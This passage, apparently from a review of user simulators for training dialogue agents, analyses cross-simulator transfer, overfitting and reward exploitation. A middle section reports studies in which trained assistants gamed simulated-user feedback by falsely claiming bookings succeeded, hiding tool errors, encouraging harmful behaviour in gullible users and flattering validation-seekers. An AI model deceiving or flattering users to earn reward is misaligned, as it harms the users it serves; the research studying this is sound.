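A test with all these controls can still be too easy to pass if the two simulators are very similar. Suppose that, whatever the conversation so far, they would reply differently at most 1% of the time. In a conversation with ten user turns, they would then behave identically from start to finish at least 90% of the time. No agent's success rate could differ between them by more than 10 points, however badly it had overfitted, so a small raw drop would be almost no evidence about the agent.

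Frampton and Lemon (2006), in *Learning More Effective Dialogue Strategies Using Limited Dialogue Move Features*, trained flight-booking policies with one user simulator and tested them with another. They built both simulators from the same travel calls. The 4-gram simulator bases its reply on the last three acts in the conversation, and the 5-gram simulator on the last four. Their main question was whether a policy improves when its state includes the latest moves in the conversation, and they switched simulators as a precaution.

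The paper's best type of policy averaged 54.90 when trained on the 4-gram simulator and tested on the 5-gram one, and 56.24 the other way round. The maximum was 85. The two averages are similar, but the paper reports no final matched tests, so readers can't calculate either the raw drop or the shortfall. The training curves show conversations with the training simulator, but they can't replace matched tests because the agent was still exploring, which lowers its score.

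More seriously, Frampton and Lemon point out that in both simulators, the chance of mishearing a word doesn't depend on whether the system misheard it before. A real recogniser that fails on a caller's pronunciation of "Boston" will probably fail on it again, whereas in the simulators asking again eventually works. The learned policies filled and confirmed every slot in testing, but the original systems, talking to real callers, filled 84.6% and confirmed 63.7%.

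The policies also learned never to transfer a call to a human operator. That makes sense if the system eventually understands every slot, but it could be a mistake with a caller the system can't understand. Testing with the other simulator could not reveal this problem, for the same reason that the Cambridge test missed the opening request for all four slots.

Lemon and Liu criticised this experiment in 2007 because simulators trained on the same data do not represent different types of user. Their own two simulated users differ much more in behaviour. But both choose replies based only on the system's last move, so an agent that exploits a user's lack of memory could do well in all 16 cells.

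Suh and colleagues built their simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter language model so that differences between the trained assistants would come from how each simulator was made, not from the underlying model. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the simulators all share any habits they keep from that model. To look for exploits, a tester would want at least one simulator with a different design and different data, even though it would then be harder to tell which difference caused a drop.

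### Grading agents and grading simulators

Researchers use the table to choose an agent or to judge the simulators by the agents they produce. A developer with four trained agents who wants to know which will cope best with users it hasn't met can look for the highest score in each column or the lowest in each row. Hou, Fang and colleagues (2019) used the table to judge simulators in *A Corpus-free State2Seq User Simulator for Task-oriented Dialogue*. They trained a policy with each of five simulators, tested every policy with all five, and gave each training simulator its policy's average score. Their own neural simulator came first for movie booking, with an average success rate of 55.1%, compared with 43.8% for an agenda-based simulator.

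Such an average depends on which simulators are in the table. Hou and colleagues used four neural simulators and one agenda-based simulator, so a policy that suits neural simulators had an advantage in four of the five columns. The average also includes each policy's matched test, where overfitting raises the score.

Leaving the matched test out of each policy's average introduces a different error, because each average then omits a different column. In Lemon and Liu's table, the policy trained with cooperative users in high noise has the best average over all four columns, 41.76. Without the matched tests, the policy trained with uncooperative users in high noise leads by 39.74 to 38.99, because its average omits the hardest column. Averaging the shortfalls instead restores the original order.

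A cleaner solution is to test all the agents with held-out simulators. Phan and colleagues used nine of them to compare their simulator with GPT-5.5 as a training partner. Agents trained with their simulator did better with all nine than agents trained with GPT-5.5. A held-out simulator has no native agent, so the tester can't calculate a shortfall without training an extra agent on it for reference. The tester can still rank the agents within each column.

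The two purposes also require different amounts of evidence. A developer choosing between finished agents needs enough test conversations but doesn't need additional training runs, because customers will use the finished agent itself. A claim that one simulator trains better agents than another is about all the agents each simulator might produce, so one agent per simulator is a sample of one, however many conversations the tester runs with it.

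Researchers can also grade simulators without training any agents. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares six simulators with real users, using the users' behaviour in 351 recorded sessions and their satisfaction with nine agents. This comparison measures how closely a simulator resembles people, but it doesn't directly measure what an agent will learn from the simulator.

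## Why do agents learn to exploit a simulator's quirks?

A simulator can resemble people closely on average and still train a bad agent, because training concentrates on the conversations in which the simulator's errors raise the score. The agent doesn't have to recognise these errors to exploit them. The learning algorithm reinforces whatever behaviour earned more reward, regardless of how much of that reward came from flaws in the simulator rather than from serving the user.

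### Choosing the best score favours errors

A policy's score with a simulator is its true value with real users plus an error:

score(π) = value(π) + error(π)

Here π stands for a policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest score. Call that one π̂, and call the policy that is truly best for users π*. Since π̂ scores at least as high as π*, rearranging gives

error(π̂) − error(π*) ≥ value(π*) − value(π̂) ≥ 0

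The chosen policy's error is therefore at least as large as the best policy's error, and real users can lose at most the difference between the two. In the earlier flight-booking example, the simulator overrated the double-question agent by 1.2 points and correctly rated the agent that asked one thing at a time. The limit was therefore 1.2 points, and callers lost 0.4.

Errors that average zero are enough to cause this. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from the decision analysts Smith and Winkler, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 100 options, the highest would average about 2.5.

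Running more conversations reduces random errors like these, but not errors in how the simulator replies. A simulator that is accurate on past data can still have such errors. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that optimisation can systematically exploit a model's prediction errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

Robotics researchers have the same problem with simulated physics, where a policy that exploits a modelling error can damage the real robot. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimization bias. Their learner trains on n sampled versions of the physics, each with its own masses and friction. If Ĵₙ(π) is a policy's average score on those n versions and J(π) is its average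 over all possible versions, then

E[max Ĵₙ(π)] − max J(π) ≥ 0

The first term is larger because each sample gets the policy that happens to suit it. Muratore and colleagues also show that the first term cannot rise, on average, as n grows. But their result assumes the real world comes from the same distribution as the samples. If every simulated user is more cooperative than real people, sampling more of them won't remove the error.

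### Small differences add up over a conversation

A simulator that is accurate enough at every turn does limit the damage. Suppose that, after any conversation so far, the replies of two users differ by at most e in total variation. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two users assign to any set of replies. If it is at most e, one can pair up their random choices so that they give the same reply with probability at least 1 − e. As with the two nearly identical simulators earlier, whole conversations then match with probability at least (1 − e)ᵀ, so the agent's success rates over T turns satisfy

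|success with A − success with B| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ ≤ T · e

For ten turns and e = 0.05, T · e is 0.5, and the tighter limit in the middle is 0.40. An agent's success rate could therefore differ by 40 points between two users whose single replies would be hard to tell apart.

Most agents won't get near that limit, because some differences between the users help the agent and others hurt it. Training with user A upsets this balance by steering the agent towards conversations where A gives more reward than the other user.

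The bound also requires e to hold in the conversations that the trained policy produces. Developers can only measure a simulator's accuracy on conversations they already have, as the Cambridge group did with held-out calls. Suh and colleagues describe this problem in their own user model, which was fine-tuned on conversations people had with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. As a new assistant changes during training, it can steer conversations into situations that this data doesn't cover. The user model may then reply unrealistically, and the assistant can learn to exploit those replies.

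One proposed remedy is to start each simulated conversation partway through a real one and simulate only a few turns. Errors then have less time to build up, but the assistant may not learn that a clarifying question helps several turns later. Another is to collect new conversations between people and the updated assistant and retrain the user model on them, which brings back the expense that simulation was supposed to avoid.

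A conversation can also drift because the simulated user doesn't react as a person would. *PRISM-X* (2026) measured how much each side tried to build a personal relationship. When people talked with a language model, each side's behaviour influenced the other's at the next turn. Simulated users kept trying at a high, steady level however the model responded, and the model gradually disengaged. Simulated conversations may therefore become less like human ones as they go on.

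### An invented example

Suppose simulator A answers a bare implicit confirmation ("You're leaving from Boston") with probability 0.9, and simulator B answers it with probability 0.2. Both answer an explicit confirmation ("Are you leaving from Boston?") with probability 0.8. These numbers are invented, but the difference resembles the one behind the Bigram policy's poor results in 2005. The agent must confirm four slots, one at a time, and repeats each confirmation until the user answers.

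| Policy | Average turns with A | Average turns with B |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit confirmation | 4 / 0.9 ≈ 4.4 | 4 / 0.2 = 20 |
| Explicit confirmation | 4 / 0.8 = 5 | 4 / 0.8 = 5 |

When each turn is penalised, training with simulator A favours implicit confirmation because it saves about 0.6 turns. With simulator B, implicit confirmation adds 15 turns. The learner will find the small saving with A quickly, because it reaches two standard errors after about 23 conversations with each policy.

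The example also shows how a simulator can pass an accuracy check and still give misleading results. If bare implicit confirmations make up 1% of the system's turns in the recordings, and A and B differ by 0.7 after those turns and not at all after the others, their average difference is 0.007. With this average, the bound would suggest that success rates can differ by at most 7 points over ten turns. But the policy trained with A uses a bare implicit confirmation at every turn. If a call succeeds only when the agent confirms all four slots within ten turns, this policy succeeds almost 100% of the time with A and 12% with B. The explicit policy succeeds 99.9% of the time with both.

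### What the quirks look like

The Cambridge policies earned more reward by opening with a request for all four slots because the simulated user was too cooperative. Simulated users built on language models are too cooperative in another way, agreeing with the agent when it is wrong. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent can exploit this by seeking the simulator's approval instead of completing the task. *PRISM-X* found that simulated users were more sycophantic than people from the outset, which is evidence that the quirk exists. Whether a given agent exploits it depends on the reward, since a reward based on checking the final booking gives no credit for agreement alone.

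A simulator may also leave out a behaviour altogether, as the Bigram simulator left out silent callers. The agent is then not penalised for ignoring that behaviour.

If a simulator's wording is predictable, an agent can memorise a phrase that reliably gets a useful reply. Suh and colleagues argue that role-playing simulators react in nearly the same way each time, whereas people vary much more. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on training customer-service agents, describes prompts that draw extra hints out of the simulated user. Predictability also speeds up the search for other quirks, because a small gain shows up in fewer conversations when replies vary less.

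Simulated language that is too clean leaves out the difficulty of understanding the user. When a simulator produces only dialogue acts, developers add speech recognition errors afterwards. Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, object that these errors depend mostly on how words sound, while such a simulator represents only their meaning, so it has no basis for making "Boston" and "Austin" easy to confuse. Text-based simulation has a similar problem when a role-playing user sends orderly messages, because real people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated.

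### When the simulated user supplies the reward

In most of the experiments so far, the reward depended on whether the agent had filled the slots or changed the database correctly. If the reward is the simulated user's satisfaction, the agent can also earn it by misleading or flattering the user.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had gone through. In other conversations, it acted as if it had never tried to book the ticket, or talked the user out of the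 trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

A cross-simulator test would probably miss the false confirmation, because the behaviour exploits the limits of what any user can observe. A second simulated user can't see the error, and a real traveller can't either, at least until the day of the flight. Comparing the assistant's message with the tool's output would reveal the lie immediately.

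In another of their tasks, the assistant played a therapist, and a few users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Those users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as violence or drug use. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage such behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice.

Mixing ordinary safety data into the training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another language model discard harmful conversations before training helped in some tasks. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

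All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback is unrealistic for people in general. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward such behaviour. The 2% result supports that argument, provided the conversation contains clues to who those users are.

Clues about which users want flattery matter a great deal. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the agent can't tell these users from the rest. The researchers used the simulated users from *RLVER*, a method for training empathetic chatbots in which the user's emotion score is the reward. About a quarter of these users (24.6%) privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0 to 50% and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each mix.

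The test used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community decides whether they were at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the posters the community had judged at fault that they were not in the wrong. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training. With no such users in training, it stayed at 34% to 36%.

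The model might have lost the ability to tell who was at fault, or it might have become readier to side with anyone. Signal-detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses and F the share of at-fault posters, and let z convert a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means that it endorses people more readily. Before training, H was 0.61 and F was 0.34, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered c by 0.46 or 0.69, depending on which language model judged the replies, but did not lower d′. The model still separated the groups as well as before, but it endorsed everyone more readily, including people who asked to be told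 if they were wrong. Among at-fault posters, endorsement rose by 11 points for those who made this request and by 13 points for those who made no request.

When the researchers told the model each user's goal during training, it flattered mostly the users who wanted flattery, much as the therapist had done. When the goals were hidden, the opening message didn't reliably show what a user wanted, so the model learned a compromise level of flattery for all users. That level depends on the proportion of simulated users who want flattery, which whoever builds the set of users chooses. If the proportion among real users is different, the model will flatter them too much or too little.

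The effect persisted in one comparison that replaced the original reward with another language model's rating of the whole conversation, made without access to the user's goal or emotion score. When half the simulated users in training were validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty still rose by 13 points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The rater could see how the user had reacted, so its ratings probably still reflected the user's preference. These experiments used one family of simulated users, and the results could differ with users who reward flattery less.

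### Exploitation or lack of practice?

An agent can do badly with a new user without having exploited the simulator it trained on. If the simulated travellers never change their minds, the agent gets no practice handling a changed destination. It may handle one no better than it did before training, but it hasn't gained any reward from a false belief about travellers. By contrast, an agent that repeats bare confirmations because they worked on its simulator has learned a habit that hurts it with other users. Either problem can produce the same shortfall in performance when the agent meets a new user.

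Comparing the agent with its untrained version helps to separate exploiting quirks from lacking practice. With the fine-tuned user model, Suh and colleagues' assistant trained on basic role-playing users scored 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the native assistant and 60.9 for the untrained one. Its training therefore helped overall with this user, at least according to the judges that had also supplied its reward. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant with role-playing users whose first messages came from real people. When the fine-tuned model played the user, this assistant fell further behind the native one as the conversation went on, but with its own simulator the gap stayed roughly flat. They attribute the widening gap to harder follow-up messages that the assistant had never met in training, which is a lack of practice.

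A test score that falls while the training score rises is better evidence of exploitation. Kreyssig and colleagues trained five restaurant-booking policies with a neural simulator, stopping after 1,000 or 4,000 conversations. The longer training raised the average success rate with that simulator from 95.4% to 96.6%, but lowered it with an agenda-based simulator from 97.3% to 94.0%. The fall occurred with all five random seeds, which would have a 1-in-32 chance of happening if each score were equally likely to rise or fall. If the policies had only lacked practice with the agenda-based simulator, their success rate with it would normally have leveled off. *LOGIGEN* reports a similar rise and fall for a language-model agent.

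Even this pattern isn't conclusive, because an agent can forget skills that its simulator never requires. The untrained model may have known how to deal with an angry customer, then forgotten during long training with polite ones. Its score with angry customers would then fall during training even though it had found no flaw to exploit.

Reading the transcripts can show whether an agent is exploiting a simulator's quirks. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models trained on scores from a small language model acting as judge. The models wrote overlong replies, repeated recent turns word for word, and put several alternative replies in parentheses. All of these tricks worked less well on a stronger judge that wasn't used in training. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of the tricks but led to others.

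A small sample of transcripts can miss behaviour aimed at a few users. If 2% of users trigger it, 100 randomly chosen conversations have a 13% chance of including none of those users. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often missed the problem, and recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training. The agent's written reasoning is an unreliable guide, because the agent almost always justified harmful advice there as good for the user.

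A tester who suspects a particular habit can check it directly by changing only the simulator's response to that habit. In the invented example, the tester could make simulator B answer bare implicit confirmations 90% of the time and leave its other replies unchanged. The implicit policy would then need an average of 4.4 turns instead of 20, so that one difference between the simulators would account for its entire loss.

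## How well did policies transfer between rule-based and neural simulators?

In 2005, Schatzmann and colleagues concluded that a policy trained on a good simulator also does well on poorer ones, while a policy trained on a poor simulator fails on better ones. Five papers published between 2018 and 2024 ran the same kind of test with an agenda-based simulator, by then the standard choice, and a neural one. All five found that the neural-trained policy did better with the agenda-based simulator than the agenda-trained policy did with the neural one. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) called it a common observation that policies overfitted to one simulator may fail with another simulator or with people.

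That comparison mixes policy quality with simulator difficulty. When we account for difficulty, only the earliest of the five experiments clearly supports the idea that transfer works in one direction.

### Restaurant search in 2018

Kreyssig and colleagues trained their neural simulator on 1,609 recorded conversations between people and a restaurant-search system. At each turn it takes in the system's latest act, the user's goal and the history, and writes a reply word by word. The agenda-based simulator it competed with produces dialogue acts instead of sentences. The researchers trained five policies with each simulator, using different random seeds, and tested every policy with both simulators in 1,000 conversations. A conversation succeeded if the system met the user's constraints and answered the user's questions. These are the average success rates after 4,000 training conversations:

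| Trained with | Tested with neural | Tested with agenda-based |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| Agenda-based | 45.5% | 99.5% |

The agenda-trained policies have a transfer shortfall of 51.1 points with the neural simulator, compared with 5.5 points for the neural-trained policies with the agenda-based simulator. Simulator difficulty explains very little of this difference, because the two matched scores are only 2.9 points apart.

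The best of the five agenda-trained policies reached only 71.5% with the neural simulator, and the other four averaged 39%. With the agenda-based simulator they were trained on, all five scored within about two points of each other, so a developer who ran only that test could not have told the best from the worst.

Most of the agenda-trained policies' failed conversations probably got stuck, like those of the Bigram policy in 2005. A success added 20 points and each turn subtracted 1, so their average reward of −7.6 at 45.5% success implies about 16.7 turns per conversation, compared with about 6.9 for the neural-trained policies. If the agenda-trained policies' successful conversations also took about seven turns, their failed ones lasted nearly 25, which was the limit.

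The paper doesn't say what the agenda-trained policies got stuck on. One possibility is errors in language understanding. The agenda-based simulator supplied dialogue acts directly, but the neural simulator produced sentences that a parser based on text patterns had to decode, so the policies may have had no practice with the parser's mistakes.

Between 1,000 and 4,000 training conversations, the neural-trained policies got worse with the agenda-based simulator, which is the sign of overfitting discussed earlier. The agenda-trained policies improved slightly with both simulators, from 98.4% to 99.5% with their own and from 42.3% to 45.5% with the neural one. So only the policies that transferred well show the usual sign of overfitting. The agenda-trained policies may have transferred badly because they learned something within the first 1,000 conversations that doesn't work with the neural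 simulator, or because they never learned something it requires.

Kreyssig and colleagues also tested four of the policies with people recruited online, using 250 conversations per policy. From both the neural-trained and the agenda-trained policies, they took the one that did best with the neural simulator and the one that did best with the agenda-based simulator. Users judged that the neural-trained policies succeeded in 91.8% and 93.4% of conversations and the agenda-trained ones in 90.0% and 88.5%. The average difference was about 3 points, just under two standard errors, compared with 51 points on the neural simulator.

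The two tests differ in ways that favour the agenda-trained policies in the human trial. One of the two policies tested with people was the one that had reached 71.5%, which wasn't typical. Every goal given to people was also achievable, while simulated users sometimes wanted a restaurant that didn't exist and had to change their goal. But a success rate of about 90% with people still suggests that the neural simulator greatly underestimated how well these policies would do in practice.

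In both groups, the policy that did best with people had also done best with the simulator it was not trained on. The paper interprets this as overfitting that carries over to real users, but the differences of 1.6 and 1.5 points are both smaller than their standard errors.

### From restaurants to whole trips

The later tests used MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations in which one person plays the user and another the operator. A single conversation can involve a hotel, a restaurant and a train. This makes writing rules for a simulated user much more work, which was a large part of the appeal of neural simulators.

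Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-independent User Simulation with Transformers for Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, introduced TUS, a neural simulator that decides for each slot whether to mention it and where to take its value from. They trained policies with the common reinforcement-learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) for 200 rounds of 1,000 conversations, using five random seeds. The policy trained with the rule-based agenda simulator succeeded 93% of the time with that simulator and 58% with TUS. Lin and colleagues attribute this 35-point drop to overfitting.

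The agenda-trained policy's success rate fell 35 points, from 93% with the agenda-based simulator to 58% with TUS. The policy trained on TUS succeeded only 69% of the time with TUS, so the agenda-trained policy fell short of it by 11 points. The other 24 points of the drop are the difference between the two policies' scores with the simulators they were trained on. The TUS-trained policy scored 79% with the agenda-based simulator, 14 points below the agenda-trained policy. On this measure, the policy trained on the supposedly more general simulator transferred slightly worse.

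The training curves fit the paper's interpretation better. The agenda-trained policy's score with TUS barely rose during training, so most of what it learned seems to have been of little use there. This shows a limit of training with the agenda-based simulator, but it doesn't show that training with TUS produces more general skills. In a trial with people, policies trained with either simulator succeeded 83% of the time.

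### GenTUS and the 28-point drop

The same group's next simulator, from Lin, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *GenTUS*, produces both a dialogue act and the sentence that expresses it. It is a fine-tuned version of BART, a pretrained language model. The researchers compared it with two versions of the agenda-based simulator, which follow the same rules but word their replies differently. One fills in sentence templates, and the other uses a neural text generator called SC-GPT. Each score is an average over five policies with 400 test conversations each:

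| Trained with | Agenda, templates | Agenda, neural wording | GenTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 78% | 63% | 50% |
| Agenda, neural wording | 74% | 57% | 45% |
| GenTUS | 68% | 43% | 53% |

The paper contrasts two results in this table, a 28-point drop when the template-trained policy moves to GenTUS and a 15-point gain when the GenTUS-trained policy moves to the agenda-based simulator with templates. Only the GenTUS-trained policy seems able to cope with an unfamiliar simulator.

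The template-trained policy's score drops by 28 points when it is tested with GenTUS, but that leaves it only 3 points below the native GenTUS policy, which gets 53%. The other 25 points are the difference between the two policies' scores with the simulators they were trained on. Because of this difference, the GenTUS-trained policy would have to gain 25 points with the template simulator to equal the native policy there. It gains 15, so its shortfall is 10 points.

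With 2,000 conversations per cell, the 3-point shortfall is about two standard errors, not counting differences between training runs. The template-trained policy also has the higher average over the three test simulators, about 64% compared with 55%. This average favors it because two of the three simulators are agenda-based, but it still leads by 6 points if those two together count as much as GenTUS.

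All three policies in the table do best with the template version, so Lin and colleagues are right that it is the easiest test. But the table doesn't establish their other claim, that training on GenTUS makes a policy more general.

The evidence for GenTUS comes from conversations with people, 300 per policy. The GenTUS-trained policy succeeded in 86% of them, compared with 79% for the policy trained on neural wording and 75% for the template-trained one. Its lead over each of the others is statistically significant. This ranking is the reverse of the ranking by average score in the table. The trial used only the best policy trained with each simulator, as measured on that same simulator, so the results are better evidence about those three policies than about the policies each simulator would usually produce.

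### The same simulators in ConvLab-3

Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) tested the agenda-based simulator, TUS and GenTUS together in *ConvLab-3*, a toolkit for building dialogue systems. This time the policies and simulators exchanged dialogue acts, so wording could not affect the results. They also used a stricter definition of success, under which a booking for the wrong day or number of people counts as a failure.

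| Trained with | Agenda-based | TUS | GenTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based | 93% | 71% | 56% |
| TUS | 87% | 79% | 59% |
| GenTUS | 89% | 86% | 63% |

The agenda-trained policy scores 37 points lower with GenTUS than with the agenda-based simulator, but 30 of those points are the difference between the two policies' scores with the simulators they were trained on. With GenTUS, the agenda-trained policy scores 7 points below the GenTUS-trained policy. The GenTUS-trained policy scores 4 points below the agenda-trained policy with the agenda-based simulator.

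The GenTUS-trained policy does well throughout the table and has the highest average, 79%, compared with 75% for the TUS-trained policy and 73% for the one trained with the agenda-based simulator. It is the best policy with both GenTUS and TUS, and with TUS it beats the TUS-trained policy by 7 points. The TUS-trained policy therefore can't have found the best available behaviour, so part of GenTUS's advantage may be that it is easier to learn from. Zhu and colleagues conclude that GenTUS trains the most robust policy. Their table supports this much better than the one in the original GenTUS paper, although they report no margins of error for it.

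The GenTUS paper and ConvLab-3 compare the same pair of simulators but differ on which policy transfers better. In the GenTUS paper, the GenTUS-trained policy has the larger shortfall, 10 points versus 3. In ConvLab-3, the agenda-trained policy has the larger shortfall, 7 points versus 4. The experiments differ in whether the simulator's words reach the agent, how they define success and how they prepare the policies, and neither paper isolates the cause. Which policy transfers better may therefore depend as much on the rest of the system as on the simulators.

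### A language model plays the user

In *DuetSim*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2024) built a user simulator from two prompted language models. The first model works out the user's next dialogue act step by step, and the second checks it against a list of requirements. If the second model finds an error, it sends the act back with the violated requirement. They used the simulator to train a conventional policy that exchanges dialogue acts, again with PPO on MultiWOZ tasks.

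| Trained with | DuetSim | Agenda-based |
|---|---|---|
| DuetSim | 46% | 83% |
| Agenda-based | 41% | 88% |

The paper concludes that training on DuetSim greatly improves generalisation, because the policy trained on DuetSim scored 83% on the rule-based simulator, while the policy trained on the rule-based simulator scored 41% on DuetSim. But the same 42-point gap appears when each policy is tested on the simulator it was trained on, with scores of 88% on the rule-based simulator and 46% on DuetSim. The gap therefore comes entirely from DuetSim being harder. On the other simulator, each policy scores 5 points below the policy trained there, and both policies average 64.5% across the two simulators. Each result is averaged over only 100 conversations, so neither 5-point shortfall is distinguishable from zero.

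The paper also reports task completion rates by a looser standard. By that standard, the agenda-trained policy falls short by 9 points with DuetSim, and the DuetSim-trained policy falls short by 4 points with the agenda-based simulator. This favours DuetSim, but a 5-point difference is too small to mean much in a sample of this size.

DuetSim may also be difficult because its own errors cause conversations to fail. In a separate comparison in which each simulator talked to a dialogue system, the agenda-based simulator achieved its goal 97% of the time in about 10 turns, while the best version of DuetSim did so 74% of the time in about 17 turns. In one example from Luo and colleagues, DuetSim without its checking model asks what food a restaurant serves before saying which restaurant it means. The checker reduces such errors, but many probably remain, given the 74% success rate. Learning to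 handle them doesn't necessarily prepare a policy for talking to people. The researchers asked people to rate the simulators' conversations, but didn't test the trained policies with people.

### Does transfer only work in one direction?

The table below applies the same calculation to all five papers. The raw gap is the neural-trained policy's score with the agenda-based simulator minus the agenda-trained policy's score with the neural simulator. This is the comparison that makes transfer look one-directional. For the GenTUS paper, the agenda-based simulator is the version with templates.

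| Experiment | Raw gap | Shortfall of agenda-trained policy | Shortfall of neural-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreyssig and colleagues, 2018 | 48.5 | 51.1 | 5.5 |
| Lin and colleagues, 2021 (TUS) | 21 | 11 | 14 |
| Lin and colleagues, 2022 (GenTUS) | 18 | 3 | 10 |
| Zhu and colleagues, TUS | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| Zhu and colleagues, GenTUS | 33 | 7 | 4 |
| Luo and colleagues, 2024 (DuetSim) | 42 | 5 | 5 |

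All six raw gaps favour the neural-trained policy, by 16 points or more. The shortfalls strongly favour it only in the 2018 experiment. In the other experiments, the two policies' shortfalls differ by at most 7 points, and the largest difference favours the agenda-trained policy.

A little algebra shows what the remaining asymmetry means. Writing a for the agenda-based simulator and n for the neural one, the agenda-trained policy's shortfall minus the neural-trained policy's shortfall is

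[J(n, n) + J(n, a)] − [J(a, a) + J(a, n)]

The first bracket is the neural-trained policy's total over both simulators, and the second is the agenda-trained policy's. So once difficulty is removed, saying that transfer works in one direction is the same as saying that one policy is better on average over the two simulators. One policy was better by a wide margin in 2018, but not in any later experiment.

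Which of the small differences is larger also depends on the scale. A fall from 93% to 89% is smaller in percentage points than one from 63% to 56%, but it might be worse because it raises the number of failures by more than half. The ConvLab-3 results for GenTUS therefore reverse when measured in odds. When tested with the agenda-based simulator, the policy trained on it has 1.6 times the odds of success of the GenTUS-trained policy. When tested with GenTUS, the GenTUS-trained policy has only 1.3 times the odds of the agenda-trained policy. The 2018 result has the same direction on either scale.

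There is fairly strong evidence against the claim that harder simulators are better for training. People who make the claim often treat "harder" and "more realistic" as the same thing. In the GenTUS paper, two agenda-based simulators differ only in their wording, which comes from templates in one and from the neural model SC-GPT in the other. Every policy scores lower with the SC-GPT wording, yet the policy trained on it does worse than the template-trained policy with all three test simulators, including the SC-GPT one. SC-GPT leaves out or invents slot values about three times as often as the templates do, and the paper suggests that these errors prevented the policy from learning fully.

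The 2021 experiment includes an even harder simulator, VHUS, with which no policy succeeded more than 11% of the time. The policy trained on VHUS had shortfalls of 31 points with the agenda-based simulator and 32 with TUS. The shortfall from the agenda-based simulator to VHUS was only 2 points, but the low success rates with VHUS left almost no room for a larger one. Lin and colleagues suspect that VHUS failed because its designers built it for a single domain.

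In VHUS's original domain, booking movie tickets, a policy tuned on an agenda-based simulator transferred well to it. *User Modeling for Task Oriented Dialogues* (Gür, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2018) introduced VHUS along with several related neural simulators. The tuned policy satisfied the user's goal exactly in 94.3% to 96.2% of conversations with the five neural simulators, so a policy trained on the same simulator it was tested with could have scored at most 5.7 points higher. An earlier version of the policy, trained only on example conversations, scored between 75.7% and 91.9%, so tuning on the agenda-based simulator improved results with all five.

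The neural simulators had learned from 10,000 conversations generated by an agenda-based simulator, so they probably behaved much like it. This result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that agenda-trained policies fail with neural simulators. Transfer is likely to depend more on how much two simulators' behaviour overlaps than on whether one uses rules and the other a neural network.

Hou and colleagues also trained their neural simulator, State2Seq, on conversations generated from rules. In their five-way comparison, it led the agenda-based simulator by 11.3 points for movie tickets (the text of the paper says 6.36) but by only 1.6 points for restaurants. The paper reports averages, not the scores for each pair of simulators, so readers cannot calculate shortfalls. In a small test with two experts, the agent trained with State2Seq succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 57.1%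 for the agent trained with the agenda-based simulator. The paper reports 50 conversations per agent, but neither rate is possible with that number, so the sample size is unclear.

By 2019, researchers were studying the choice of simulator itself, as *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) did for restaurant search. Differences in difficulty between simulators remain a problem when language models play the user. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) gave several models identical personas and instructions and found that DeepSeek-V3.2 almost never accepted the untrained agents' proposals. By contrast, medical agents trained in *ATPO* (2026) with Qwen3-8B as the user scored almost the same when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct took over the role.

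## What happens when the simulated user is a large language model?

Most of the policies discussed so far chose from a fixed list of dialogue acts. A language-model agent and its simulated user both write free text, so the agent can influence the user through wording and tone as well as through what it asks. This gives the agent many more ways to find, by chance, a message that gets a useful reply. The underlying model can also hold a conversation before it interacts with any simulated user. A developer can then train the agent by reinforcement learning, or only tune its prompt and the software around it.

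The simulated user is usually a language model prompted to play a role. Its behaviour depends on the model and the prompt, but the developer can read only the prompt. Under one set of guidelines for τ²-bench, printed in *InfoPO* (2026), the simulated customer must "be helpful and cooperative" and carry out the agent's requests promptly. In the benchmark's telecom tasks, the customer has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes a simulated customer that said it was turning airplane mode off but never used the switch. Another gave its name and phone number in its first message, although its prompt instructed it to wait until the agent asked.

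### The same agent with different users

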